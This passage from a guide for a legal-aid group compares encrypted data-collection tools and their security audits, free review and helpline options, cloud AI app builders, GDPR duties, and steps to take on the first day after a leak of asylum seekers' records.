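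The setting matters because storing records on the European server may not protect them from American investigators. KoboToolbox's *Data Processing Agreement* lists the company's address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, from the law firm CMS, explains that the Act extends American demands to data in a provider's possession, custody or control. With the setting on, the company would have only encrypted submissions to hand over. KoboToolbox's security page doesn't name an independent audit but links to a Trust Center, so a group should look there for a recent one or ask the company. ODK, a similar form tool, also offers end-to-end encryption and reports independent audits and simulated attacks on its hosted service.

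GlobaLeaks, which lets whistleblowers send reports to chosen recipients, is close to the intake app's add-only form. The Digital Public Goods Alliance lists encrypted reports, two-factor login and support for Tor, a network that hides a visitor's IP address, among its features. Somebody has to run the server, which may rule it out for a group with no technician. GlobaLeaks' *Security audits* lists seven published reports since 2013. The project aims for an audit at least every two years, but the latest source code review listed dates from 2022. ISGroup's *Surface Analysis and Network Penetration Test* (2024) covered only what outsiders could reach over the network. Its one high-severity finding was an exposed administrative interface.

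Tella encrypts photos, recordings and documents on a phone, so it could protect a caseworker who has to photograph evidence. Tella's *Security and privacy* describes an Android version that can be disguised as a working calculator and a button that deletes the app's files in an emergency. It also states that anyone who opens the phone's settings can see that Tella is there, and that a photo shared through WhatsApp leaves an unencrypted copy outside the app. The Android version from Google's store contains two Google trackers for crashes and usage, while the one from the F-Droid store has none.

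Radically Open Security's *Penetration Test Report* (2024) found two moderate flaws in Tella, three low ones and one of unknown severity. The testers started from another firm's earlier report and studied how the app had changed since then. Any update released after they finished in August 2024 would need a similar review.

Audited tools can still have flaws. A third audit of Uwazi, a database for human rights groups, found eleven problems, one of them critical. HURIDOCS's *Uwazi undergoes third independent audit to ensure security* reports that the developers fixed them all. 7ASecurity (2025) found nine vulnerabilities in Círculo, an app for checking on people's safety. One high-risk vulnerability let attackers cut off the service. The advantage of such tools is that specialists look for the flaws and developers who understand the code fix them.

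### Free reviews and helplines

A group that generates an app for sensitive data will struggle to get a free review. The Open Technology Fund's *Security Lab*, which paid for the Uwazi audit, accepts applications from outside projects relevant to internet freedom. A tool that many groups could use has a better chance than a form built for one clinic. The fund also lost its US government grant for a time. Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge ruled that the termination was unlawful and that the fund must receive $43.5 million.

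The security company Least Authority has also offered free reviews. As of January 2025, its *Pro Bono Security Consulting* invited applications from open-source projects and nonprofits short of resources. For some kinds of review, it asked for detailed documentation, which a vibe-coded app may not have. The company publishes its final reports. Several chapters of the legal-aid group could improve their chances by sharing one documented app instead of each generating their own.

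Helplines are easier to reach, but they give advice and emergency help rather than full code reviews. *Digital Security*, from the international digital-rights nonprofit Access Now, describes a free helpline for activists, journalists and civil society organisations. In September 2026, Access Now still listed it as open around the clock in every region. Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* warns that the cuts have weakened the wider support network, and the helpline's director also discusses them in Newsjunkie's *Digital security for dangerous times*. According to Tech Policy Press' *How civil society is fighting to protect digital rights amid global crisis*, the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline in Pakistan takes thousands of cases a year despite burnout and too little money. Before collecting data, a group should find out which helpline would take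 its call and in which language.

### Conflicting advice about cloud tools

Groups will find contradictory guidance, particularly on cloud services, which keep data and software on another company's computers. In June 2025 the Human Rights Foundation told activists to prefer cloud-based AI tools, such as Replit, Lovable and v0, to agents running on their own devices, so that they could choose which files to give the AI. *Vibe Coding*, a guide by the Welsh charity ProMo Cymru, also suggests Lovable for launching a real web tool and lists forms among the things staff can make. It compares prices and ease of use but doesn't discuss personal data.

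The Red Cross handbook is much more cautious. Marelli (2024), in *Cloud Services*, tells organisations to assess the risks before they store personal data in the cloud and to be ready to cancel the project. He advises organisations with legal immunities to encrypt the data and hold the keys themselves. He also warns that data can almost never be deleted from a public cloud, because of the many backups. Raab-Gray, in the handbook's *Cloud and Government Access*, adds that a government can demand records from the provider and that the organisation may never find out.

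The advisers disagree largely because they have different data in mind. The Human Rights Foundation wanted to protect the files on an activist's laptop, while the Red Cross authors wanted to protect the people in an organisation's records. The legal-aid volunteer can follow both sets of advice by using a cloud tool to build with invented cases and keeping real cases out of the tool.

The Human Rights Foundation has since become more cautious. Its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) calls corporate AI tools "vulnerabilities for activists". The foundation's toolkit, *AI for Individual Rights*, still recommends Replit for basic websites. For sensitive work, it recommends OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, connected to a private model or one that runs on the user's own computer.

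This would keep the group's plans from an AI company, but it could make the app less secure. The foundation acknowledges that models on personal devices are less capable, and in the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, the weakest model was also the least secure. The toolkit's vibe coding advice covers who can see the activist's prompts and files but not who can read the finished app's database, so an app written with a private model can still leave its case list open.

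Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* deals with that danger more directly, warning that basic errors in AI-written code have let attackers break into startups. The Red Cross advice is the safest of these for client records, but it assumes the organisation can negotiate contracts and inspect its suppliers. A small group can follow its main points by collecting less data and choosing a tool that lets the group hold the encryption key.

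### Legal duties in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to charities and volunteer groups as well as companies. The legal-aid group is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. The app builder and the database company are normally "processors", which handle the data on the group's behalf. Marelli warns that an organisation stays liable to the people in its records for breaches by its cloud provider. The law therefore gives some support to Lovable's argument that customers must protect their own apps' data, although processors have security duties too.

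The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Immigration status isn't on the list, but an asylum story will almost always reveal information that is. To record such a story, the group needs a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent or needing the information for a legal claim.

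The law requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfection, but a group that put asylum stories in an app nobody had checked would find that decision hard to defend. A group must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. In it, the group explains what it will collect, why it needs each item, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the danger. The threat model and the table of fields would supply much of this for the intake app. If a high risk remains, the group must consult the regulator before going ahead.

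A group must report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to harm people. If the risk is high, the group must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only when the risk is high. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal, but a group that plans for 72 hours would meet either deadline.

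The Cyber Resilience Act, a newer European law aimed mainly at businesses, sets security rules for software and devices supplied commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. A group that makes a web form for its own use isn't supplying a product, so the Act shouldn't apply to it. The Act also leaves out many stand-alone online services, probably including much of what hosted app builders do. Coding tools that people install on their own computers are more likely to be covered.

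New product liability rules will apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a company that sells a defective app builder could be liable. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a loss of privacy alone. A woman whose husband found and injured her after a leak might have a claim if she could prove that a defect caused her injury. It is unclear whether a flaw in a generated app counts as a defect in the app builder. The GDPR offers a more direct claim, including for distress, and the legal-aid group would probably be the first organisation to face it.

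### The first day after a leak

Suppose a researcher emails the legal-aid group to say that anyone can read the case list. The volunteer should write down the time, because the 72 hours may already be running, then turn off outside access in the database's dashboard and make the file storage private. Taking the website offline isn't enough if the database still answers direct requests. After that, the group should cancel the secret keys, sign everyone out and change the passwords, using a device it has no reason to suspect.

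The group should save the server and database logs, the researcher's email, and a copy of the code and settings before the volunteer deletes anything or tells the assistant to fix the flaw. Either step could destroy the evidence of who read the records, and some hosts keep logs for only a day or so. The group should also save a list of the people affected, because if it deletes its database, as Sapphos did, it may not otherwise know whom to warn. It should keep these files on an encrypted drive, and nobody should paste their contents into an AI chat.

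Once the group has closed access, it can call a lawyer and a helpline. Neither needs real case records to give initial advice. If the logs don't go back far enough to show who read the list, the group should assume that somebody read it.

The group should first contact the people in most immediate danger, such as a woman whose husband may now have her address. A text reading "Your asylum records have leaked" could expose her if he reads her phone. A caseworker should call her at the time she said was safe, speak her language, and check who has answered before mentioning the group. The caseworker can then tell her which details were exposed and for how long, what the group still doesn't know, and who can help her move or get legal advice that day.

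At ten minutes a call, warning the 600 people recorded in the first version of the app would take 100 hours, compared with two hours for the 12 in the redesigned version. The drawback of early deletion is that if an intruder had been copying requests for months, the group would no longer have the phone numbers of people who never became clients, and might have to reach them through a public notice or other community groups.

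Callers should also tell people how to check later messages, because attackers may send false alerts, as they did to DEICER's users. Anyone who gets a message about the leak should ring the office on a number they had before the leak, and not use a number or link in the message.
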